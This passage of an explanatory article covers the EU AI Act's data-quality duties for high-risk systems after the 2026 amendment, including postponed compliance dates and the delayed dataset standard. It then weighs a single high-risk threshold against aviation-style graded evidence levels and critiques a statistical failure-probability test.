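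For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and gas supply, the provider assesses its own compliance and keeps documentation for the national authorities. Nobody outside the company has to open the dataset before the system goes on sale. For a medical device that needs outside assessment, a notified body (an organisation authorised to assess products) checks the AI duties along with everything else. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps the notified body's right to full access to the datasets where it needs it. It also keeps the rule that if the training data falls short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, even if the test results were good.

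### New dates and a missing standard

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the substance of these data duties alone. It moved a permission to use sensitive personal data for detecting bias into a separate article, and it postponed the duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses
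- 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components.

A system on the market before its compliance date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 10 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. The EU can add similar requirements to those laws, as EASA is preparing to do for aviation. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a shift to a sectoral approach. Medical devices stay under the Act, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace some of the Act's duties.

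Providers have to wait for a standard to learn what "sufficiently representative" means in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets. The project began in September 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body. The standard is to include metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The Commission first wanted the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, then by August 2025. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) reported that only the standard on quality management had appeared.

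The delay could affect who checks the data. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following official standards. The manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if official standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for the system, including those on data. If neither exists by August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

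### One threshold or several steps

In aviation, the amount of evidence required increases from level D to level A. The AI Act instead applies all the duties in Article 10 to providers of high-risk systems and none to providers below that threshold. A provider of software that ranks applicants for summer jobs therefore has the same data duties as a provider of a safety component for a city's gas supply, and both may assess their own compliance. The wording leaves some room for judgement, since data that is "sufficiently representative" for ranking applicants might not be for preventing explosions, but the provider has to decide how much more is enough. The amended Act is more explicit about company size. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size, provided they keep the same rigour.

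Stepped requirements put the most effort where a failure would do the most harm, and developers know in advance what a higher level will require. Regulators can also start with minor functions and learn from them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the amendment mainly postponed them. The delay does not help a provider whose system is barely above the threshold.

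Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to go further than steps. They propose that an authority set a permitted failure probability for each use, and that a statistical test then show whether the system meets it. Their test, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates the chance that one will cross a threshold c:

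P(failure) = 1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, the result is about one in a billion. This assumes the scores follow the normal curve out to six standard deviations, but the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies little more than three out. The test also uses inputs that somebody chose. If none shows a street at night, the calculated probability does not cover driving at night. Levy and Perl cite aviation as their model, but aviation rules set such limits for whole systems and do not require a measured failure rate for software.

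One argument for a single set of duties is consistency. The amending regulation describes the Act's rules as ensuring a consistent and high level of protection across health, safety and fundamental rights. Harms to these are hard to put on one scale. Aviation can rank failures because most of the harm is injury or death, but it is much less clear whether wrongly rejecting 10,000 job applicants is worse than slightly injuring one person. Graded duties would also require someone trustworthy to assign the level. In aviation, a separate safety assessment does this and a regulator reviews it. Most providers of listed AI systems assess themselves and would have an obvious reason to choose the lowest level.

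Graded levels of evidence therefore suit products that can cause physical harm when they fail and that already undergo an independent safety assessment. The EU has largely accepted this by leaving aircraft, cars and machinery to their own laws. Gas supply failures could also be ranked by severity, but the AI Act treats gas supply like recruitment. The dataset standard could still require more evidence where lives are at stake, although StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, which summarises the draft, mentions metrics and methods but no levels.
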